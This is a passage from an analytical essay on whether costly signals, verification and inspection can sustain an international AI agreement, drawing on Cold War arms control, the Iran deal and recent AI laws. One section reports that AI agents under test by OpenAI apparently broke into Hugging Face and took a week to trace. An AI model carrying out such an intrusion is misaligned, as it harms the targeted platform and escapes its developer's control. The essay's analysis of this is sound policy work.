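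However, the range also narrows as confidence falls. At 10 per cent confidence, the first step must be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the major agreement, and at 5 per cent confidence, between 10 and about 11 per cent. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, call this a Goldilocks problem. With ranges this narrow, their case is stronger than Kydd's general result suggests, because no ministry can measure an agreement's importance to within a few percentage points.

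Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, committed players recognized each other most easily when the first round had intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. Governments have more time and advice than laboratory subjects, but they have more to lose from a mistake.

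In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recommend joint work on AI verification methods and shared protocols. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together on nuclear verification in the Joint Verification Experiment. Bucknall and colleagues chose these areas because they carry little risk, but in Kydd's model a low-stakes first step is weak evidence of commitment, because a government planning to cheat would take it too. Verification research may be a partial exception, since such a government would be helping to build tools that might catch it.

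### Gorbachev's tank divisions

Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. He argues that Mikhail Gorbachev won American trust by doing things that an expansionist Soviet leader would not have done, including withdrawing forces from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 without waiting for the West to do the same. According to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, Gorbachev meant the cuts as proof of his policy and hoped they would build trust with the incoming American administration.

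The kind of forces he offered to cut mattered more than the total number. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, the six tank divisions he promised to withdraw and disband made up more than 40 per cent of the Soviet tank divisions in Eastern Europe. A government that wanted to attack Western Europe would have needed those divisions, while one that wanted only to defend itself could do without them and would even save money. The cuts thus met Spence's condition, although a peaceful Soviet Union may have given up very little by making them.

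Some people at the time doubted that they met it. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that the Soviet Union was running short of recruits and would have struggled to maintain a force of 5.1 million anyway. It also asked whether the cuts would fall on combat troops or on construction workers in uniform. If an expansionist leader short of recruits would have made the same cut, the announcement was no evidence of Gorbachev's intentions. The shortage could well explain the cut of 500,000 troops, but it doesn't explain why he would give up tank divisions near the front.

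Others doubted that the cuts went far enough or would last. The Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* explains that Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still have outnumbered NATO's. Some officials under President George H. W. Bush suspected a scheme to divide the United States from its allies. Petersen, writing on Soviet military planning, argued that the general staff could mobilise again for an offensive if it had enough warning time. That limits what the cuts proved about Soviet intentions, but they still had practical value because Moscow would have needed longer to prepare and NATO would have had more time to notice.

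The timing is a harder problem for anyone who gives the cuts most of the credit. In the spring of 1988, about six months before the speech at the United Nations, President Reagan said in Moscow that he no longer thought of the Soviet Union as an evil empire. By then the two countries had signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Kydd also counts as a costly signal. Wheeler, Baker and Considine study that treaty in *Trust or verification* as a case of leaders accepting vulnerability.

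Some political scientists think the reassurance began even earlier, with reforms inside the Soviet Union. Gorbachev released the dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, and the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 that year to 80,000 in 1988. The West could hardly exploit such reforms, so Gorbachev could make them even while he distrusted Washington. Reforms like these offer a way around the Goldilocks problem, because a first step doesn't have to be small if the rival can't exploit it. But a government's treatment of dissidents is only indirect evidence of whether it will keep an arms treaty.

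The 1988 cuts were also a political risk for Gorbachev. The Los Angeles Times article *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika* recalled that Nikita Khrushchev had defied his generals with similar cuts in the 1960s and lost his job. But a leader who takes personal risks proves only his own intentions, and his partners must also consider who might replace him.

### AI laws as signals

*The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2022) argues that leaders' choices at home can shape their reputations abroad, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. If so, a government might reassure a rival by regulating its own AI companies, but only if a government that meant to cheat would lose a lot by regulating them.

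In 2026, Illinois passed a demanding AI law, SB 315. Companies that train the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Skadden. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the largest must regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their own models internally, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets this as covering every major developer in the world.

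Illinois's SB 315 would barely hinder a US federal government that signed a cap on training runs and planned to break it. The law contains no cap, and because a state passed it, it is weak evidence of what the federal government intends. The fines are also small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is less than 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need an audit.

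The law is better evidence that the United States could keep an agreement than that it intends to. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their safeguards work. After several years of audits, American officials would know much more about what the companies do, so their promises about the companies' conduct would be more credible. But a government that meant to cheat would want that knowledge too, so a rival could not infer good faith from the audits. The audits might still make cheating riskier, because an auditor could come across a secret project. Foreign governments would learn less than American officials, since developers publish only redacted audit reports.

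The European Union's penalties are much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand information, test models itself, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

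A fine of that size would constrain a company, but it does less to constrain the EU. If European governments secretly wanted a company to break an international limit, officials at an EU institution would decide whether to punish it. Many of the leading companies are American, so the EU gives up little of its strength by being strict with them. Illinois's fines are small, but its law has an advantage here because the state attorney general, who enforces it, does not answer to the president.

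The White House Accord of September 2026 is the weakest signal of the three. It has no legal force, so a government that planned to cheat could have signed it as easily as a committed one. Trump's public signature might hurt him politically if voters remembered it and cared. But no foreign government is a party to the accord, and a secret breach of an international cap would not necessarily break any promise in it.

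The companies could send a stronger signal by changing their plans. According to *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, leaders can show that they mean to cooperate just by saying so, if firms under heavy competition then make expensive changes because they expect an agreement. If AI companies cancelled chip orders because they expected a cap, a leader who secretly planned to break it would have harmed the companies he needed. If the companies kept ordering chips, a rival would have reason to think that they did not believe him.

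### Exemptions, repeals and closed governments

Domestic rules usually bind companies but not governments. Illinois' definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have the same exclusion. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could therefore obey these laws while running a secret AI project.

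One reply is that governments depend on private companies for engineers and computing, so strict rules for companies make a secret state project harder to staff and supply. This is a fair point where companies do most of the leading work, but it is weaker if the government builds its own data centres. A better signal would bind officials directly. For example, a law could make it a crime for them to exceed an agreed cap and protect employees who reported a violation. Passing it would be a small burden for a government that meant to comply, while one that planned to cheat would risk being reported by anyone on the project.

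Legislatures can also repeal what they pass. A survey described in the Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* found that political polarisation in the United States lowers foreign trust in the country whichever party is in power. The survey covered American reliability in general and on nuclear matters, not AI, but foreign governments could reasonably have the same worry about an AI law that only one party supported. SB 315 is partly protected against being weakened. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers may follow a federal standard instead only if it matches the Illinois requirements on risk assessment and independent audits. Congress could still override state law altogether.

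Repeal is at least public, so a rival that sees a legislature debating it has more time to prepare than if the government cheated in secret. Quietly ceasing to enforce the law while keeping it on the books is more dangerous, because outsiders may take much longer to notice.

Governments in closed political systems have fewer ways to bind themselves. Democratic leaders have opponents who can make an issue of a broken promise, and Slantchev, who studies military coercion, reports the common view that this makes their signals more believable. Where one party controls the courts, the press and the legislature, a new law restrains the leadership only as long as the leadership wants it to. If China passed a law identical to SB 315, Washington would have less reason to believe that anyone would enforce it against the Chinese government's wishes.

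Gorbachev's record shows that a closed government can still send convincing signals. He led a one-party state, but foreigners could observe his most persuasive acts, such as letting people emigrate and pulling back tanks. For AI, the equivalent might be dismantling a data centre or selling its chips abroad while others watched. But outsiders would also need to know how many other data centres the government had, and a closed government may have to let foreign inspectors check that number before others believe it.

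## The argument that incentives, not information, are the obstacle

Suppose foreign inspectors count every data centre in a country, and its government convinces them that it currently intends to keep the agreement. Next year the government will decide again whether to comply, perhaps under new leaders or with more to gain from cheating. Some theorists think agreements fail because governments can foresee these later decisions, and that more information would only let them foresee a breach more clearly.

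In the invented treaty, A had to be 60 per cent confident in B before it would sign. Suppose A knows for certain that B's present leaders are committed, but B will soon hold an election, and a party that would cheat as soon as it took office has an even chance of winning. Signing is then worth about −1 to A, the same as when A was 50 per cent sure of the present leaders. But now B has nothing to reveal, because it knows no more about the election than A does. A costly signal would help only if it also bound the next government.

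### Partners who understand each other perfectly

War is expensive, so two governments that expect the same outcome should prefer to settle on something close to it and avoid the expense. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments may fail to settle. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, meaning that a settlement would suit both sides but at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon treats these as distinct mechanisms, and in his examples of commitment problems neither side hides information or changes its motives.

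One example is a pair of gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot, however well they know each other. Repeated dealings do not help, because whoever is shot in the back cannot retaliate.

In another example, power is shifting between two states that dispute a territory yielding 1 a year. Each values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so the territory is worth 10 in all. War costs each side 1, and the winner keeps everything. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning now, but only 20 per cent from next year on. If it fights now, it expects 4. If it waits, fighting will be worth only 1, so its rival will need to offer it only 0.1 a year to avoid war. Even if the rival gives up all of this year's income, waiting is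 worth only 1.9. The declining state therefore fights, although a permanent even split would give each side 5. The rival would promise that split today, but both states know it would demand more once it was stronger.

In this model the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It claims that commitment problems in particular add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops such a system. The same problem could block a treaty. A leading country might sincerely promise not to exploit a decisive lead, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had the lead.

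As a remedy, Fearon suggests that a rising state may have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals make compensating territorial gains. For AI, that might mean giving up chips. This makes intentions matter less, as does Schelling's proposal for forces that cannot exploit an opponent's restraint, but the other side would still need to check that the chips were gone.

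### A long future helps enforcement and hinders bargaining

Theorists of cooperation usually think that governments cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for decades, because they have more to lose by cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, agrees that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce. But he argues that governments must first choose which agreement to enforce, and that a long future can delay this choice.

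Suppose a government gains 0.8 a year while both sides comply and 6 a year while it cheats unnoticed. Once the other side finds out and responds, the treaty collapses and the government gains nothing more. If it discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, Fearon's formula implies that it will comply only if the other side would detect and respond to a violation within about 17 months. If it discounts at 30 per cent, perhaps because its leaders expect to lose power, the limit is just under six months.

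Whether a government with these payoffs complies depends on how quickly others would react to cheating. It complies if they would react within a year and cheats if they would take two. A used car's quality, by contrast, stays the same whatever the terms of sale. Keohane's comparison therefore fits governments whose intentions are already fixed better than those that will decide once they see what they can get away with.

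Fearon models the bargaining as a contest of endurance. Two governments each prefer either of two agreements to none, but they favour different ones, and each holds out hoping the other will give way. In one of his examples, each government values its preferred agreement 20 per cent more than the other agreement, relative to having none. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the average delay in the slowest equilibrium is one year, with a 63 per cent chance of agreement within that year. At 5 per cent, the average delay doubles to two years. The delay grows because governments with a lower discount rate care more about the future, so better terms are worth more to them and they lose less by waiting.

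Limits on AI could lead to this kind of bargaining. A cap at the level the leading country has already reached would let its rival catch up, while freezing both countries at their current levels would preserve the lead. If both expect the terms to shape their relative power for decades, each has reason to hold out for the terms it prefers. If they expect better algorithms to make the cap useless within a few years, less is at stake and they should settle sooner, though the agreement would also be worth less.

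Fearon's main evidence is the early Cold War. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. He was holding out for better terms, not for proof that Moscow would keep an agreement. In the SALT I talks, which produced the first strategic arms agreements in 1972, the main disputes were likewise about terms, specifically which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

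The result is less certain when governments can offer compromises. Fearon's model allows only two possible agreements, and he concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when many compromises are possible. Some models then predict immediate agreement, and others predict a long delay.

### Whether institutions change anything

Keohane proposed international regimes as the remedy for doubt. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, a realist who explains world politics mainly by the distribution of power, objected in the 1990s that institutions had "minimal influence on state behavior". He thought states join and obey them when it serves their interests and ignore them otherwise. He also thought a state may refuse an agreement that benefits it if a rival would benefit more. Even perfect verification would not help in that case, since it would only confirm that the rival was gaining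 more.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied to Mearsheimer by citing his own predictions. In 1990 he had expected the European Community to weaken after the Cold War and thought that NATO might fall apart without a Soviet threat. Five years later both were expanding. Keohane and Martin also asked why governments would spend so much on institutions that made no difference, a fair question that doesn't show how large the difference is. They accepted that researchers can rarely observe institutions changing while everything else stays the same.

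They answer that relative gains matter more in some conditions than in others. They concede that institutions will not matter between two states whose interests conflict completely. In other cases, they argue, institutions can help by showing how the gains are divided, for example by disclosing allies' military spending. Two rivals that would both suffer from an AI disaster do not have completely conflicting interests. But if each cares mainly about its lead, accurate figures on the other's progress could make it less willing to keep cooperating.

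The most useful evidence in the exchange is Ronald Mitchell's finding, cited by Keohane and Martin, that oil tankers' compliance with rules against pollution at sea depended on the kind of rule. Rules about which tanks ships could use greatly reduced deliberate discharges. Limits on how much oil a ship could discharge worked less well, because a captain could break them far from any witness, but port officials and insurers could see whether a ship had the right equipment. Shipowners still wanted to save money, but the equipment rules left them less opportunity to do it by polluting.

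### What a good compliance record proves

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others concluded that deliberate cheating is rare and that most breaches result from unclear terms, lack of capacity or events outside a government's control. They recommended assistance and consultation instead of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this high compliance may show only that the treaties require little of governments.

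They compare this research to a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Governments can also choose easy commitments, because they write the treaties they will have to keep.

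Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but they show why a deeper treaty needs stronger enforcement. Countries could use an AI incident hotline faithfully for years without showing that they would keep to a cap on training.

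The depth of a real treaty is hard to measure because nobody can observe what governments would have done without it, and Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates of depth are crude. Another objection, from Fearon, is that if weak enforcement was preventing governments from reaching valuable agreements, their leaders should have been unhappy about it and looking for better ways to verify and enforce them. Downs and colleagues do not show that American and Soviet leaders saw their position that way.

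Fearon's own evidence has a similar gap. Studies of actual negotiations seldom find that fear of cheating was the main obstacle. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, found little sign of it at the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. But as Fearon points out, governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, so a study of treaty talks alone would miss the cases where enforcement is the biggest problem.

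The best-known statistical dispute about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions without the Fund's approval. In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) compared the Fund's members over time and found that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to restrict these payments.

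Comparing signatories with other members could mislead in the same way as the concerts. Suppose nine out of ten signatories leave payments free, compared with three out of ten other members. The promise might explain the whole difference, or none of it if governments signed only after deciding to free payments. The IMF encouraged this order in 1960, when its executive board advised members to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII, and to check that they were unlikely to need the restrictions again.

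von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to separate the two explanations. Her statistical model estimates the decision to sign together with later compliance, and allows for causes of both that researchers cannot observe, such as political will. Once she took these into account, the legal commitment had little effect of its own. On her reading, the treaty mostly screened governments and did little to constrain them.

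Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain states, so evidence of screening doesn't show that the commitment had no effect. They also criticised von Stein's method for its strong assumptions about how the unobserved causes are distributed. When they instead matched signatories with non-signatories that had similar measured characteristics, they still found that signing made a difference. They concluded that selection bias explains little of the gap between the earlier estimates.

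Neither method is conclusive, because matching cannot correct for political will that nobody has measured, and von Stein's correction depends on its assumptions being right. Even if a treaty did nothing but screen its signatories, it would help a government choose a partner, because a signature would be evidence about the signatory. Before a country signed Article VIII, the IMF could see whether it restricted payments and could advise it to wait. An AI treaty would lack this advantage.

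### Inspectors in Iran, an election in America

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, reported repeatedly that Iran was meeting its commitments, apart from slightly exceeding a limit on heavy water in 2016. In May 2018 President Trump left the deal anyway and restored American sanctions.

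Trump accused Iran of having lied about its past work on nuclear weapons, and critics of the deal doubted that inspectors had enough access to military sites. But his larger objection was to the terms. He complained that key limits would expire, that the deal did not cover missiles, and that Iran could come close to a bomb even if it complied fully. Inspectors could report whether Iran was complying, but their reports could not resolve his objection to the terms.

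The inspectors also monitored only Iran's compliance. Iran's greatest risk was a change of government in Washington, which no inspection could have ruled out. Iran knew this when it signed, because 47 Republican senators had warned its leaders in an open letter in March 2015 that the next president could revoke the agreement with a stroke of the pen.

Iran could risk signing the 2015 nuclear deal partly because it could undo much of what it gave up. It stayed within the main limits for about a year after the United States left the deal, then exceeded the caps on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, compared with the 3.67 per cent the deal allowed. A country that paused AI development would keep its chips and engineers, but it could not recover the time it lost.

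Verification still affected how other governments responded to the withdrawal. Because the IAEA had confirmed Iran's compliance, Britain, France and Germany blamed the United States for the breakdown and tried to keep the deal alive. When the United States tried in 2020 to restore United Nations sanctions under the deal's own procedure, most members of the Security Council said it had given up that right by leaving. The inspectors' reports made withdrawal more embarrassing and isolating for the United States, but not enough to change Trump's mind.

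### How a government would leave an AI agreement

A treaty can at least set rules for how governments leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement in which NATO's members and China cap the compute used to train a model. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

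The case for allowing exit is that governments may change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than about most other subjects. A government that cannot leave lawfully may refuse to join, or join and later cheat if it changes its mind. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips and started building, members would have a chance to resume work before it overtook them. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

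The history of such clauses explains his caution. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and it left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined, and then gave notice again. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise that withdrawal. Terms such as "extraordinary events" let the departing government decide for itself whether the conditions for leaving have been met.

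No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention, yet Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted in the 1990s that Moscow had violated it. A government that can cheat in secret has little reason to leave, so a treaty with no withdrawals may be working less well than one with several. Good verification should lead governments that no longer want to comply to leave openly. That is better for their partners, who get a warning and can resume the restricted work at the same time.

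A notice period gives less protection against a government that has planned its exit. A cap on training runs does not stop a government from buying chips, so it could stockpile them for years, give notice, and start a huge training run on the first permitted day. Finke sees a similar danger in a fixed end date, since developers who expected the agreement to lapse would prepare for it. A limit on the total stock of chips would reduce this advantage, but inspectors would have more to count.

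Some proposals would make the agreement physically difficult to break. Each signatory would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt their work by withholding it. This addresses the commitment problem directly, because a later government could not restart the work alone. It would also require each government to let a rival switch off its data centres. Finke assumes no such system exists, in which case governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

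### Promises about other people's conduct

Developers within a country may also have an incentive to breach an agreement that their government wants to keep. Even a sincere government may then make commitments it cannot carry out, a problem Keohane called irresponsibility.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's August report, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. The US government could not have reliably promised a foreign partner that it would prevent such an attack, because OpenAI itself took a week to trace this one to its agents.

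The incident is weaker evidence about a cap on training. A company's managers would normally know about a training run large enough to exceed the cap, and a government could find out by auditing the company. But a treaty that also limited what AI systems do after training would depend on the kind of control that failed in July.

Punishment can keep a sincere government out of a treaty if that government is unsure of its own companies. Suppose B is in this position, inspectors catch half of all breaches, and B loses 6 for each one they catch, whoever is responsible. B gains only 0.8 from the treaty, so it will stay out if it thinks the chance of a breach by its companies is above about 27 per cent. A smaller penalty for governments that report such breaches themselves would make joining safer. But it would also tempt governments to blame companies for breaches the governments had ordered,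 so inspectors would need access to company records as well as chips.

### Retaliation depends on detection

Defenders of the informational view have a good reply to much of this argument, because incentives to comply depend partly on information. In Fearon's model, if each side could detect and respond to the other's violations immediately, cheating would bring no gain and enforcement would not be a problem.

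Fearon's account of the Cold War supports the point. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere largely enforced itself, because each side could easily tell if the other had resumed testing and could respond by resuming its own. Talks on missile limits became practical after reconnaissance satellites let each side count the other's launchers. Fearon thinks disputes over terms were the larger obstacle to arms control in this period, but he accepts that governments could not have bargained seriously over missile limits without a way to monitor compliance.

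Fast detection also means a government does not have to predict as far ahead. Suppose the invented treaty runs for five years, and A would lose 6, spread evenly over that time, if B cheated throughout. If inspectors are sure to find a violation within six months and A can resume its own work at once, A loses at most 0.6. It could then sign even if it saw only a 15 per cent chance that B would comply to the end. A would not need to know who will govern B in four years, as long as it could recover from six months of cheating.

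That calculation fails if the damage comes early. If six months of secret work could give B a lead that A would never close, A would be in the gunslinger's position, and the inspectors' report would come too late for A to act on it.

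## The argument that inspection reveals too much, tested on past arms treaties

Inspectors would catch violations sooner if they watched more places more closely, but they would also learn more about the country, which could show its rival where it is vulnerable. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason governments seldom agree to limit their weapons.

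Military spending took about 2.2 per cent of the world's output in 2016, though rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power without paying for the weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating only partly explains why they fail to do so. A government cannot show its intentions, but it can let the other side inspect its bases and factories. If the other side would spot any violation at once, it does not need to trust the government. Keohane's committed government could therefore remove the doubt by allowing inspections, and Coe and Vaynman try to explain why such a government often refuses.

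### Enough to reassure but not to expose

In the model, government B may arm in secret, and government A tries to find out whether it has. In each round, A offers B a settlement of their disputes, and B decides whether to admit A's monitors and whether to invest in new weapons. If A discovers the investment, it can respond with sanctions, an attack or weapons of its own.

B complies if it has more to lose by being caught than it could gain by arming. Ignoring the discounting of future rounds, the condition is [λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k. Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off B would be with new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is what B spends on them. S is the most that A can offer B for complying, which is what the two save by avoiding an arms race.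 If S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 10 per cent, A must detect at least 44 per cent of attempts that have not yet succeeded. If B can arm faster, so that λ is 15 per cent, A must detect about 76 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Spies and satellites alone sometimes meet it. When they don't, B has to admit inspectors. The agreement must then also meet a security requirement, which is that A must not learn so much from the inspections that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

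The invented treaty shows how the two requirements can conflict. If B loses 6 when inspectors catch it cheating, a government that plans to cheat stays out once the detection probability, d, exceeds one-half. But suppose A could use what its inspectors learn to attack B or counter its weapons. Closer inspection reveals more, so let the information be worth 6d to A. A gains 4 from a treaty that B keeps, so B is safe only if 6d is less than 4, which means d must be below two-thirds. Any inspection system with a detection probability between one-half and two-thirds would work. If B's other secrets lie closer to what the inspectors must see, and the information is worth 10d, B is safe only if d is below two-fifths, so no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe.

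In that case B refuses inspection even if it has nothing illegal to hide. A cannot tell this refusal from a cheater's, so A's original doubt remains.

The severity of the trade-off depends on how much inspectors need to see and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning it into weapons. The material is produced in reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, slow and few. Assembling weapons is quicker and takes less space, and a government could do it at any of many military bases, disguised as work on conventional explosives. To verify a ban on assembly, inspectors would have to enter those bases, where they would also see much that is unrelated to the ban.

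Without the trade-off, the model always produces a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. If A sees everything, B arms no faster by cheating than it would without a treaty, and A responds no later. This holds even if the new weapons would be decisive and A would be slow to counter them. But the model assumes that rounds are short, so that arming seldom succeeds before A can react. The result may not hold for an AI project that could succeed before then.

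### Battleships, satellites and reactors

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work without anyone's permission. Limits on military aircraft would have required inspectors in civilian factories, because those factories could quickly switch to making bombers.

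Britain had a particular reason to keep inspectors out. Its military stocks had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack. Inspection would have made Britain's commitment to an arms treaty more credible, but if French inspectors had seen the stocks, France might have stopped believing the Locarno promise.

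In a later study, published in 2023, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. They looked at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they learn more about other things when the technology is widely used.

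| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on intelligence or restrict inspectors |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: close inspection of a narrow range of activities | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s: almost no agreements |

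Satellites moved into the worst group as they became more capable. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States refused but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Nuclear plants are just as ambiguous, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But inspectors in a power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments have been more willing to admit them.

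Biotechnology is the exception in the worst group, because governments did sign a treaty banning biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe still count this case in favour of their argument, because the treaty has no working verification.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies these distinctions to AI and finds that large computing clusters fit neither extreme. They are conspicuous industrial sites that use a lot of power, which helps a monitor. But one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A monitor checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing. This suggests that a limit on the number of chips would be easier to inspect than a limit on how they are used.

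### Three inspections or seven

In the talks on banning nuclear tests, the trade-off became a dispute over how many inspections to allow each year. Seismic stations could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year and the United States proposed 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961 and accused the West of wanting only to send in spies. Nikita Khrushchev revived the offer in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962, and by February 1963 the United States had lowered its proposal to seven.

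Khrushchev often said that three inspections would be enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the US State Department's official record (Office of the Historian, *Summary of Print Volume VII*). Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many they needed. Daley describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much doubt to accept, because neither number came from a seismologist.

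The gap between three and seven inspections might have mattered little. In a hypothetical year with 50 unexplained tremors, inspectors choosing among them at random would have had a 6 per cent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test with three inspections, and a 14 per cent chance with seven. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would have improved those odds, but a government determined to rule out even one secret test could hardly have been satisfied with either number of inspections.

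Moscow complained about spying by inspectors, but the fear of spying also extended to "black boxes", the sealed, uncrewed seismic stations that negotiators discussed. Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that the three sites Moscow suggested for them were near Los Alamos, Hanford and Savannah River, all centres of American nuclear weapons work.

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The two superpowers moved their testing underground and kept developing new warheads, the Soviet Union until 1990 and the United States until 1992.

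Better instruments did not settle the dispute. American opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests pointed out that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity sends out a weaker tremor. How far a cheater could exploit this depended on the rock, the digging and other signs that might give the test away, but opponents assumed the conditions that most favoured the cheater. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which provides for on-site inspections. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

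### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned governments from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

Soon after signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Outsiders had one strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, many of whom had lived or worked downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and American intelligence could not prove otherwise. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after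 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

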